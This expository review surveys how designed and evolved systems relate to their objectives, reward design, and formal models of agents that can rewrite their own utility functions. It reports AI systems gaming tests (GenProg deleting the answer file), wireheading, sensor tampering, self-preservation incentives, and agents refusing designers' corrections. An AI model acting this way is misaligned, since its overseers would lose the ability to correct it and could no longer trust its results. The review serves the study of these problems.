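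Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, tried to explain why genetic algorithms had found only modest use in engineering when the same mechanism had produced eyes and cheetahs. He argues that an engineer's customer fixes the target in advance, as if by contract. The fitness function encodes that target, so it must stay fixed too.

Natural selection has no objective specified in advance. It favours any trait that gives an advantage. Cheetahs became very fast, but stealth or a different metabolism might have worked as well. People can describe the design as "for speed" only in hindsight. A breeder who insists on speed from the start rules out the alternatives and may never get a good design.

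A fixed specification can also give the search too little guidance. Toffoli imagines evolving a camera from assorted materials. If the fitness function checks only whether the finished object takes pictures, every early attempt scores zero and selection cannot favor one over another. If the function also rewards intermediate steps, such as a lens or a light-tight case, the engineer must already know most of how to build a camera, and the algorithm saves little work. An experiment with self-copying programs supports him. *The artificial life lesson*, a software company's newsletter, reports that Richard Lenski and three collaborators found in 2003 that a complex logical operation often evolved when the simpler operations it could be built from were also rewarded, but never when it was the only one rewarded.

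In nature, the fitness of a design changes with the environment. Toffoli doubts that environmental change achieves much by itself. Species easily keep up with slow change, but they don't have to do anything remarkable to manage it, and sudden large changes wipe them out. Change at an intermediate pace can drive fast evolution, but if conditions go back and forth, most of the resulting adaptations cancel out.

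The exception is a species that forms part of its own environment, like trees competing for sunlight. Suppose trees of equal height each collect 10 units of light, a tree one metre above its neighbours collects 13, and every metre of trunk uses up 1 unit. In a stand of 2-metre trees, each tree has 8 units left for making seeds. A 3-metre tree would have 10, so taller trees spread. Once they have taken over, each has only 7 units left, but a 4-metre tree would have 9. Being taller than the neighbours is an advantage at every stage, even though the stand as a whole has less and less left for seeds. Because the trees themselves set the height needed to compete, it never rises too fast for them to follow. Toffoli suggests that such races may account for most evolutionary change.

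His contrast needs a qualification, because whether a standard moves depends on how one describes it. Selection has always favoured trees that leave more offspring than their rivals, and only the height that achieves this has changed. Some designed systems work the same way. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a conference paper on learning after deployment, discusses TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon by playing against itself. Its opponent improved whenever it did, while the rules for winning stayed the same. The real difference is that a contract can name a particular feature, such as speed, and go on rewarding it after it has stopped being useful, whereas natural selection stops favouring speed when it no longer helps organisms leave more offspring.

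### Explicit and implicit goals

In *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, Menezes (2016) classifies intelligent systems by their relationship to their utility function. Designed systems, such as chess programs and self-driving cars, have an explicit utility function that their creator determined. Evolved systems have an implicit one, and their ultimate goal is for the species, rather than the individual organism, to persist. Menezes calls this goal "almost tautological", since replicators that copy themselves successfully keep doing so and the others go extinct. He regards hunger, loneliness and the desire for status as rough heuristics that evolved because they helped people persist.

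If he is right, a desire to keep existing is not a universal feature of intelligence, and we should expect it only in systems that come out of an evolutionary process. (Menezes also argues that a designed superintelligence would eventually rewrite its utility function and stop doing useful work, which is a separate claim.)

He admits that genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, is a less clear case. The programs' ultimate goal could be persistence, as with any evolved system. But people have built the environment so that a program persists by solving a problem they want solved.

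Like the warehouse robot, though, an evolved program can stay in use without pursuing its own survival. A person writes the test that determines which programs survive, and a surviving program that sorts lists may contain only instructions for moving items.

Survivors also don't necessarily do what the person wanted. The same newsletter describes GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by mutating it and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. When the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, GenProg produced a program that returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with a file of correct answers, and GenProg produced a program that deleted the file. Every program, including its competitors, then got a perfect score. Menezes's implicit goal describes the process that selected these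 programs better than it describes the programs.

### Rewards that serve a separate fitness measure

An animal that learns from hunger fits both of Menezes's categories. It evolved, but it also has something like an explicit objective, which is to stop being hungry. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, model this with two levels of adaptation. At the lower level, an agent spends its life learning to collect reward. At the upper level, a search compares reward functions by how well the agents that follow them do on a separate fitness measure, $F$. The optimal reward function is

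$$r^*=\arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here $E$ is an environment drawn at random from some range, and $h$ is the history of an agent that spends its life in $E$ learning from reward function $r$. The agent's objective function is $r$, and the governing criterion is $F$.

The simplest choice is to reward the agent for fitness itself. Because that reward is among the candidates, the optimal reward can never do worse than it. Singh and colleagues asked whether another reward could do better.

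In one experiment, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Their locations vary between environments but stay the same throughout an agent's life. Fitness goes up by 1 for every step on which the agent isn't hungry, and drinking adds nothing. But a thirsty agent can't eat, and after each drink the agent has a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst. Fitness peaked when thirst lowered the reward by 0.04, and some reward functions made avoiding thirst so rewarding that the agents didn't eat often enough.

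Selection for eating produced agents with a second final goal, avoiding thirst. The agents didn't have to work out that water helps them eat, because their reward included a penalty for thirst from the start.

The gap between reward and fitness can be much larger. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes a simulated bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm waits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches it. The search considered rewards of the form

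$$r=\beta_F\,\phi_F+\beta_c\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where $\phi_F$ is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. The second term therefore rewards the bird for doing things it hasn't done recently. These were the average results over 200 lifetimes of 10,000 steps:

| Reward function | Weight on eating, $\beta_F$ | Weight on novelty, $\beta_c$ | Worms eaten |
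|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that received reward only for eating did far worse than one moving at random. It got stuck because its model of the world wrongly predicted food where it had found food before. With the novelty reward added, the bird kept searching the corridors systematically. Someone who read the best reward function without knowing its history might conclude that the bird was built to explore and that eating was a minor interest.

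The novelty reward changes which policy is best for the bird, whereas potential shaping does not. It helps because the bird's model is faulty. Singh and colleagues say that fitness alone would work as a reward if an agent lived long enough, in a stable enough environment, and learned by a method guaranteed to find the best policy. They quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do best to maximise its expected number of descendants. Real creatures lack that understanding, so evolution favours a taste for food and sex. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, apply the same reasoning to artificial agents. They separate an agent's internal rewards from its designer's goals and select the rewards that best serve those goals.

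The best reward can also change with the environment. In a third experiment, food sits in closed boxes and escapes unless the agent eats it immediately after opening one. Some agents lived for 10,000 steps with food always available, while others lived for 20,000 steps with empty boxes for the first half. In both cases, the best reward function made opening a box rewarding in itself, so the second group practised on empty boxes and was ready when food arrived. But for a hungry agent with two closed boxes, opening one raised the reward by 0.12 when food was always available and by only 0.04 when it arrived late. This difference can't be attributed to the food supply alone, because the two groups also had different lifetimes and the researchers searched a coarse grid of reward values.

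No agent in these experiments changed its own reward function. The researchers wrote the fitness measure and ran the search, which covered 54,000 candidates in the boxes experiment. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) sets up the same two-level problem and allows the fitness measure to come from a human operator or an automatic procedure. Using an automatic procedure removes the human from one step, but someone still has to choose the procedure.

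### Adapting without end

A system with a fixed objective may never finish adapting to it. In the usual view of reinforcement learning, an agent looks for the best policy and can stop learning once it finds one. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines the continual setting as the one in which the best agents never stop learning.

One formal definition of a continual learning problem starts with a set of ways of behaving, called a basis, such as every possible setting of the weights in a particular neural network. A learning rule picks one member of the basis after each new experience. An agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it behaves like the same member forever. A problem is continual if none of the best agents ever stops learning.

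Abel and colleagues illustrate the definition with a grid world that has ten layouts, each with its own walls and rewarding locations. At every step, the layout has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing without warning. They compared two versions of a standard learning algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring. One version always corrected its estimates by 10% of the error, while the other made smaller and smaller corrections until it effectively stopped learning. Over 250 runs, the version that kept learning earned more reward on average, which Abel and colleagues call unsurprising.

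In this experiment the rewarding locations kept moving, but the researchers judged the agents by average reward throughout. A system can therefore keep adapting forever under a fixed standard, so we can't infer from its continual learning whether it revises its goals.

According to Behdin and colleagues, most deployed reinforcement learning systems don't keep learning because their makers freeze them after training. They argue that a system should keep learning if its world is too complex for it to master and it still receives a reward signal. One of their examples is Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its makers update it from users' responses in cycles of about two hours. As a result, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Another example is the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose software learns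 how to match drivers with passengers. Each match moves a driver, which changes the matches possible next, so the software, like Toffoli's trees, partly creates the conditions it must adapt to.

In both products, people decided what to reward. Behdin and colleagues list changing goals as one of four reasons for continual learning, along with the effects of a system's own actions, outside changes and unfamiliar situations. But they note that designers or other stakeholders often impose the new goals. The consequences of failure also differ from those in nature. When programmers reject a suggestion, the reward falls and the next update adjusts the model, so the product stays in use despite its mistakes. It would face something closer to natural selection only if it did badly enough for the company to withdraw it.

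### Can any behaviour count as maximising something?

Every system maximises some function, but this is too weak to support the sceptical view that designed and evolved systems differ only in how we describe them. A function that gives 1 point whenever a system does what it actually does, and 0 otherwise, gives a perfect score to a rock and to a forager whose broken sensor steers it away from food.

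Similarly, Abel and colleagues prove, for learning, that any agent can be understood as if it were searching through a basis, and that there are infinitely many such bases. A problem that counts as continual under one basis may not count under another. They argue that this doesn't make their definition empty, because in practice engineers choose a particular architecture and learning rule within the limits of available memory and computing power.

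The same defence works for objectives. An engineer can edit the warehouse robot's near-miss penalty and watch the robot switch routes. Editing the sceptic's function would not change the robot's route, because the function only records the robot's behaviour. The engineer also can't use it to predict what the robot will do in a new environment until someone has watched the robot there. This argument is weaker for trained networks, as are others that rely on finding an objective in the code.

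A stronger version of the reply uses a function that can predict which lineage will take over, such as the long-run growth rate of the seeds. The lineage with the highest growth rate takes over, so selection seems to maximise an objective that differs from a designed one only in that nobody wrote it down. This description is fair when the environment doesn't depend on the population, as with weather, which the seeds don't affect.

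Selection can't always be described as maximising a fixed score, because organisms can change the conditions for their own success. Toffoli gives the example of crabs that evolve stronger claws for crushing oysters. If the claws become too effective, the oysters disappear and strong claws are no longer an advantage. Suppose the claws then weaken, the oysters recover, and eventually both are exactly as they were at the start. If selection had been maximising a score that depended only on the crabs and oysters, the score would have risen throughout the cycle and ended higher than it began. But the crabs and oysters are the same as at the start, so their score must be the same too, and therefore no such score exists. A designed objective, by contrast, gives the same outcome the same score until someone revises the objective.

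### Natural selection or breeding?

Researchers disagree about whether AI development itself follows the designed or the evolved model. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition is already pushing it towards natural selection. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) summarises the argument as follows. Many developers build AI systems with different features, and competition determines which features become common. Natural selection often favours selfish characteristics, so AI systems will tend to acquire them.

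A trait is "selfish" here if it expands the influence of AIs at the expense of humans, whether or not the system intends it. An AI that puts people out of work by automating their jobs counts as selfish even if it has no concept of humans. So does an AI that helps people build more capable AIs that are harder to interpret.

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more from above. They compare AI development to animal domestication because people decide which systems to develop further and can select for obedience and docility. In *The Selfish Machine*, a popular version of the argument, Boudry (2025) says that whether to fear a superintelligent computer depends crucially on whether it evolved by natural selection, a brutally competitive process that tends to produce selfish creatures.

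Hendrycks anticipated the breeding objection. He answers that developers who select against selfishness may make their systems less competitive, while others win with more selfish ones. He also argues that selection of an AI by people for its competitiveness "is easily interpreted as natural selection", so nearly all industrial AI development already counts.

The second answer proves less than it seems to. If any selection for commercial success counts as natural selection, whether it favours selfish systems depends on what customers buy. If they refuse to pay for assistants that ignore instructions, obedience spreads. The definition of selfishness is also broad enough to include a power loom that put weavers out of work, so traits that meet it could spread through every AI product without giving any of them a drive for self-preservation.

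Hendrycks's first answer is harder to dismiss, because nobody controls a whole industry the way a dog breeder controls which animals reproduce. Each company might make its systems slightly more independent because its rivals have done so, and the industry could end up with a result that no company wanted. Breeders can also select only for what they can observe. GenProg's tests for sorting favoured a program that returned an empty list, and tests for docility might similarly favour systems that are good at passing them.

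Both sides see danger in AIs that copy themselves and compete without human supervision, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral". They disagree about how much of this danger exists while people still select the AIs. At present, developers choose which models to build on and customers choose which ones to pay for, but nobody decides the overall standard that results from these choices.

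## Formal models of agents that can rewrite their own utility function

Designers have to store an objective somewhere in a machine, and a capable enough machine might find a way to edit it. Theorists disagree about whether it would then change the objective. Menezes expects it to replace its utility function with one that any outcome satisfies. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that almost all systems would protect the function they already have. They disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about whether the agent judges the edit by its old utility function or the new one.

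### The argument for keeping a goal

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short conference talk, Omohundro (2009) points out that a change to an agent's software affects everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm improves the agent's whole future, while a changed goal could spoil it, as judged by the agent's current goal. His example is a book-loving agent that takes up burning books at an arsonist's suggestion and from then on works against what it used to want. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a page on his website, he gives the milder example of a chess robot that would resist an extra goal of playing checkers because it would then play less chess.

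Bostrom uses the term "goal-content integrity" for an agent's tendency to preserve its final goals. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. He considers this reason more fundamental than self-preservation, because a program that can copy itself has little need to protect any particular copy as long as some copy still pursues the goal.

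For example, suppose the warehouse robot's near-miss penalty is 6, so it takes the route by the wall. If it lowered the penalty to 2, it would drive through the packing area instead. Its current utility function scores those trips at 6 minutes, compared with 5 for the wall route, so if the robot uses that function to evaluate the change, it keeps the penalty at 6.

The argument needs several assumptions:

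- The agent has a final goal that concerns the future.
- It judges a change of goal by the goal it has now, an assumption that the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig disputes.
- It foresees how the change would alter its later behaviour.
- The content of its goal matters only through that behaviour. Storing the goal uses no resources, and nobody else reacts to it.
- It reliably picks the option that scores highest.
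- The goal keeps a clear meaning as the agent learns more about the world.

Omohundro and Bostrom both discuss cases in which an agent might have reason to change its own goals. If its utility function takes up a lot of storage, the agent might delete parts that it never expects to use. It might also adopt a final goal of keeping its promises and let others inspect that goal, so that they trust it enough to make a deal. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a similar case, in which an agent deters attackers by coming to value retribution for its own sake. A goal can also refer to the agent's own goals, as when an agent wants to become motivated by compassion.

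Threats and payments work the same way. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, a very poor system might accept money to add a marketer's products to its goals. If a chess robot expects its owners to scrap it unless it also learns to value checkers, it does better to make the change, because half as much chess is better than none. In all these cases the agent changes its final goal, but it uses its old goal to decide whether to do so.

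### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems. In their model, time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which is whatever its sensors deliver. The history $h_t$ is the list of all actions and percepts so far. The agent's belief gives the probability of each percept after a given history and action. Its utility function $u$ scores each history between 0 and 1, and its total utility is

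$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-1}u(h_k)$$

Because of the discount factor $\gamma$, the total can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma=0.9$.

Everitt and colleagues let an agent rewrite its goal by making every action a pair, $a_t=(\check a_t,\,u_{t+1})$. The first part acts on the world and the second chooses the utility function for the next step. The agent keeps its goal by choosing $u_{t+1}=u_t$. They deliberately overestimate the agent's powers by letting it install any utility function at any step without effort. They also model agents that rewrite their policy directly, and get mostly the same results. Ordinary learning doesn't count as rewriting in either version, because a standard learning algorithm follows one fixed rule for turning histories into actions, even though its response to a given situation changes with experience.

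They also assume modification-independence, which means that neither the percepts nor the utility of a history depends on which rewrites the agent has made. This excludes the marketer's payment and the inspected promise, where the world responds to the agent's goal.

An agent in this model can value an action in three ways:

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

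$$Q^{\text{ignorant}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{current policy}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{future policies}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

The hedonistic agent scores each future moment with whatever utility function it will have by then. The ignorant agent uses its present function and assumes that it will go on choosing actions as it does now, even after a rewrite. The realistic agent also uses its present function, but it predicts its actions from the policy that it will actually have. If the warehouse robot considers lowering its penalty from 6 to 2, the three calculations give different answers:

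| Agent | Penalty it uses to judge later trips | Route it expects after the change | Cost per trip if it keeps 6 | Cost per trip if it changes to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 2 | short | 5 | 4 |
| Ignorant | 6 | long | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 6 | short | 5 | 6 |

The hedonistic robot makes the change, and it has no reason to stop at 2. Everitt and colleagues prove that installing a function that always returns 1 is optimal for a hedonistic agent, because it earns the maximum of $1/(1-\gamma)$ whatever happens. They imagine an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its designers want it to look for good moves, but it finds a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility to 1, and after that it has no reason to play well.

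The ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting itself because a rewrite makes no difference to its calculation. It may or may not make one, and nothing stops it from accidentally installing a disastrous policy. A robot that never considers how its actions affect its own circuits is in a similar position.

The realistic agent declines. The theorem about it covers an agent whose initial policy $\pi_1$ is optimal by the realistic formula. At every later step, whatever percepts arrive, the policy $\pi_t$ that it then has chooses an action exactly as good as the one $\pi_1$ would have chosen, as judged by the original utility function:

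$$Q_1^{\text{realistic}}\big(h\,\pi_t(h)\big)=Q_1^{\text{realistic}}\big(h\,\pi_1(h)\big)$$

To prove it, suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would act badly after some percept. The agent assigns every percept a probability above zero, so installing the successor has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the original policy. An optimal agent therefore rejects the successor, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

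Under the theorem, a realistic agent may still speed up its code, or install a utility function with different numbers that leads to equally good actions. The guarantee covers only situations the agent actually reaches, so a later version might contain bad responses to histories that never occur. Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy is safe in the sense described above, however the agent breaks ties.

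They call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, because the realistic formula is the designers' own measure of performance. The theorem applies only to agents that value their future realistically, and is no reason to expect that a very intelligent agent will do so. They suspect that designers who overlook self-modification will build one of the other two kinds of agent, and warn that agents built to maximise reward at each step have an incentive to rewrite themselves.

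### The sliding-blocks puzzle

Menezes tests his prediction on a puzzle with eight numbered tiles and one gap in a three-by-three grid. The agent slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. After $n$ steps, a state $S$ of the board has the utility

$$u(S)=\begin{cases}100-n & \text{if the tiles are in order}\\ -n & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

From Menezes's starting position, the shortest solution takes two moves and scores 98. He then adds the option of replacing $u$ with a function that returns infinity for every state. Infinity is more than 98, so he concludes that the agent will rewrite the function, leave the tiles alone and become inert.

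The agent still has its old utility function when it chooses whether to solve the puzzle or rewrite the function. Spending one step on the rewrite leaves the board unsolved with $n=1$, which scores −1 under the old function. The rewritten agent has no reason to solve the puzzle afterwards, and each further step lowers the old score again. A realistic agent therefore moves the tiles, because solving the puzzle scores 98 under the old function.

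Menezes gets infinity by using the hedonistic rule, which scores the rewriting branch with the function that the rewrite installs. The conclusion that the agent solves the puzzle assumes that it scores both branches with its present function and foresees that it will stop working on the puzzle after the rewrite. Without that foresight, it would expect to rewrite in one step and solve the puzzle in two more, for a score of 97. It would then decline to rewrite only because rewriting takes a step. If rewriting took no steps, as in Everitt and colleagues' model, both options would score 98 and the agent might choose either.

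Menezes also argues that no safeguard designed by humans could stop a superintelligence from gaining access to its own utility function. He may be right, but a realistic agent with full access still has no motive to set the function to infinity.

Everitt and colleagues point out that a hedonistic agent might care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores, and could be hard to stop. In a milder case, it wouldn't mind being shut down. The outcome depends partly on how the new utility function scores being switched off. If the agent scores 1 at each step while it runs and 0 at each step after it is destroyed, it has a strong reason to keep running.

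A realistic agent may also cheat without changing its utility function. Suppose the agent sees the board through a camera, and the function scores the image. The agent could hold a photograph of the solved puzzle in front of the lens. This takes one step and scores 99 by its current function, more than the 98 it would get by actually solving the puzzle. Everitt and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't cover this kind of tampering. Omohundro's remedy is to define the goal in terms of the world. A chess robot whose goal is to maximize an internal count of its wins can just raise the count, but that doesn't help if its goal is to win actual games.

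### Agents that refuse corrections

The realistic robot refuses to lower its penalty, no matter who proposes the change. If its designers meant to type 2 but typed 6, it has the same reason to resist their correction as to resist a vandal's tampering. Everitt and colleagues list this as one of three drawbacks of realistic agents. The second is that an agent whose utility function is meant to improve as it learns about human preferences may modify itself to stop learning, because its future self would otherwise pursue a different function. The third is that an agent made to try random actions to discover more about the world may switch off this exploration, because it currently estimates that such actions usually lower its score.

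*Corrigibility Transformation* proposes building acceptance of corrections into an agent's goal from the start. The method takes any goal that places no value on its own preservation and constructs a second goal that gives the agent no incentive to block updates. The paper proves that an agent with the second goal can otherwise act just as it would with the first. The proof assumes that the world treats agents with either goal the same way, except that one goal may be more likely to survive than the other.

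*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) proposes giving a system goals about its own goals, or metagoals. Some keep the goal system stable, while others let it change at a controlled pace. Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not cover an agent with such a metagoal, because the agent's utility depends on which rewrites it makes. The agent might revise many of its goals, but it would use a metagoal written by its designers to decide which revisions to keep.

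### When the world model changes

Stating a goal in terms of the world creates a problem if the agent discovers that its model of the world was wrong. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental, so its utility function may refer to things that its new model doesn't contain.

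de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the agent's model of what exists. The agent can't plan until it has translated its goal. If $U$ scores the states of the old model and $\phi$ matches each state of the new model with states of the old one, then $U\circ\phi$ scores the new states. The match can be uncertain, such as a half chance of one old state and a half chance of another.

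In his worked example, an agent models its environment as a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares.

To find a translation, de Blanc looks for the $\phi$ that makes the two models simulate each other as closely as possible. If the agent translates its position into the old model, predicts the effect of a move there and translates the result back, the answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see. He measures the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence and reduces it by hill-climbing, which makes small changes and keeps those that help. The search settled on several different answers from different random starts. This was the best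 of ten runs:

| Square in the new corridor | Matching square in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

Under this translation, the right end of the new corridor has a utility of 1 and every other square has 0, so the agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

A different goal makes the translation more doubtful. Suppose the agent's old function gave 1 to square 3 and 0 to the others. By de Blanc's table, new square 4 scores 1 and new square 3 scores about 0.5, so the agent goes to square 4. That is correct if the designers chose the old square because it was one step from the right-hand door. But they may have chosen it because it was two steps from the left-hand door, in which case the agent should go to new square 3. The stored function is a list of four numbers and doesn't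 include the designers' reason.

No translation is uniquely correct because the old function never scored the new situations, and many ways of scoring them are consistent with the scores it did give. The agent can't choose a translation by consulting its present goal, as it would under the preservation argument, because that goal assigns no value to the new states until someone chooses a translation. A designer who used another measure of mismatch could get a different translation. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it becomes impractical for large models. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a stricter definition, in which a linear translation must turn one ontology's description of every case exactly into the other's. That definition applies only if both ontologies already describe every case, and the old model of the corridor has no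 description of a middle square.

de Blanc suggests that programmers specify the translation procedure before they turn the agent on, so that it has a utility for every model it might come to believe. Its scores would then follow a rule that its designers chose in advance. Another way out is to define the goal entirely by percepts, because the set of possible percepts stays the same when the model changes. Everitt and colleagues' utility functions use only actions and percepts, so their agents never face an ontological crisis. But a goal that refers only to percepts is also the kind that a photograph in front of the camera can satisfy.

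### Agents with limited reasoning

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop that assumption. Their $\varepsilon$-optimiser is an agent whose choice has an expected value at most $\varepsilon$ below the best available. They prove that if such an agent can rewrite itself, the value it loses from step $t$ onwards, compared with its original policy, can be as large as about

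$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, an agent can earn at most 10 from any step onwards. The possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.08 at step 21 and 0.68 at step 41, and reaches the full 10 at step 67.

The possible loss grows over time because of discounting. Seen from the first step, a loss of 10 at step 67 counts as only $10\times0.9^{66}\approx0.0095$, which is within the permitted error of 0.01. So the agent may install a successor that works perfectly for 66 steps and is useless after that. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the possible loss takes over 900 steps to reach its maximum.

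Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous in this model. Tětek and colleagues also study agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, belief or discount factor. With $\gamma=0.9$ again, the loss is at most 0.2 if the utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, and at most about 1.65 if the belief is wrong by 0.01. Neither bound grows with time, because the agent keeps acting optimally by its almost correct knowledge and rejects any rewrite that looks harmful by that knowledge. The preservation argument therefore applies to a slightly wrong goal as well as to a right one.

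These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate so badly. They assume that the agent can make any rewrite at any time and that no operator corrects it. The loss is also negligible under the agent's discounting, but it matters to people who care about step 67 for its own sake and included the discount factor only to make the calculation manageable.

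An agent can also go wrong when it has to estimate from limited data whether a rewrite helps. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, describe a learner that sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. It raises the polynomial's degree whenever that increases its utility. Suppose its utility is its accuracy on 20 training examples. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels on 20 distinct points, so the learner can reach a perfect score and still do no better than chance on new examples.

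Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps its general guarantee of learning from enough data if and only if there is a fixed limit on the complexity of all the models it could reach by rewriting itself. They propose that a learner accept a rewrite only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and stays under a complexity cap that depends on the amount of data. Even if its utility function stays the same, a learner can lose the guarantee by judging rewrites with a score that a more complex model can raise without learning anything.

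Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no fully automatic test can identify exactly which rewrites are improvements for all possible programs. Their proof uses a successor program that contains a copy of the test. The successor runs the test on itself, then succeeds at its task if the test rejects it and fails if the test accepts it, so the test is wrong either way. Adding randomness to the test doesn't remove the limit.

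The Gödel machine, a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. If its proof system is sound, it never accepts a harmful rewrite, but Moser and colleagues show that any such design misses infinitely many real improvements. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent avoids this problem only because their model takes the evaluation of successors as given.

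Time limits also defeat the self-referring program, since it can't finish running the test before its own time is up. A test can then find every improvement among a fixed number of candidates, as measured by a benchmark with that time limit. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of rewrites that raises the benchmark score at every round while true performance falls. With six tasks, it runs as follows:

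| Version | Correct within the limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Benchmark score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| First rewrite | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Second rewrite | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third rewrite | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each rewrite speeds up one slow answer but makes the system get another task wrong. The test can't detect the lost answers because they always arrived after the deadline. No version changes its goal or tries to deceive anyone. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer deadline, which would reveal the loss. They also note that their impossibility proof doesn't apply to a test that consults a person.

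*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats the theorems on self-modification as conditional on their assumptions about utility, rationality and successors. It adds that a constraint verified for one version of an evaluator may fail once the system revises that evaluator. It therefore recommends standards that people can test independently of the rule being revised, and a way to distinguish authorised goal changes from drift. Whether such standards would hold through many rounds of revision is an open problem.

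## Whether a goal change can be rational, and whether the goal is the system's own

In the formal models, a realistic agent keeps its utility function because it uses that function to judge any replacement. This mathematical result covers one kind of agent and does not settle whether a rational agent must judge a change of goal by the goal it already has. Philosophers disagree about that question, and about whether the goal belongs to the machine or only to the people who built it and the people who watch it.

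### Can learning about the world change a goal?

Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can act without human guidance. A self-driving car picks its own lane and speed, but people have already decided that it should drive safely from one place to another. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, contrasts this with the meaning philosophers take from Kant, in which an autonomous agent chooses its own goal, such as pursuing knowledge or justice. He argues that a machine could be autonomous in this stronger sense, though he doesn't claim that anyone can build one today.

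He calls the opposing view the finality argument, which has two versions. The first, from Omohundro and Bostrom, is that changing a final goal makes an agent less likely to achieve that goal. The second is that the agent would need a higher goal to justify the change, and by definition no goal ranks above the final one.

Totschnig admits that two obvious objections to the finality argument are inconclusive. The first is that people sometimes change their ultimate goals, as when someone gives up a political cause to devote herself to her family. Defenders reply that evolution left people with a jumble of instincts and social influences, so they never had a truly final goal to change. The second is that it seems unintelligent never to reconsider a goal, especially one like Bostrom's example of turning the whole universe into paper clips. Defenders reply that this objection projects human judgement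 onto machines.

Totschnig mainly objects to an assumption behind both versions, that an agent's goal is independent of its beliefs about the world. He argues that beliefs affect what an agent takes its goal to mean. In an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, an AI with the goal of maximising paper clips could eventually use up all the paper and all the people who might clip it. It would then have to decide whether an object that can never hold paper still counts as a paper clip. If it decides that such objects don't count, it has no reason to turn the universe into them.

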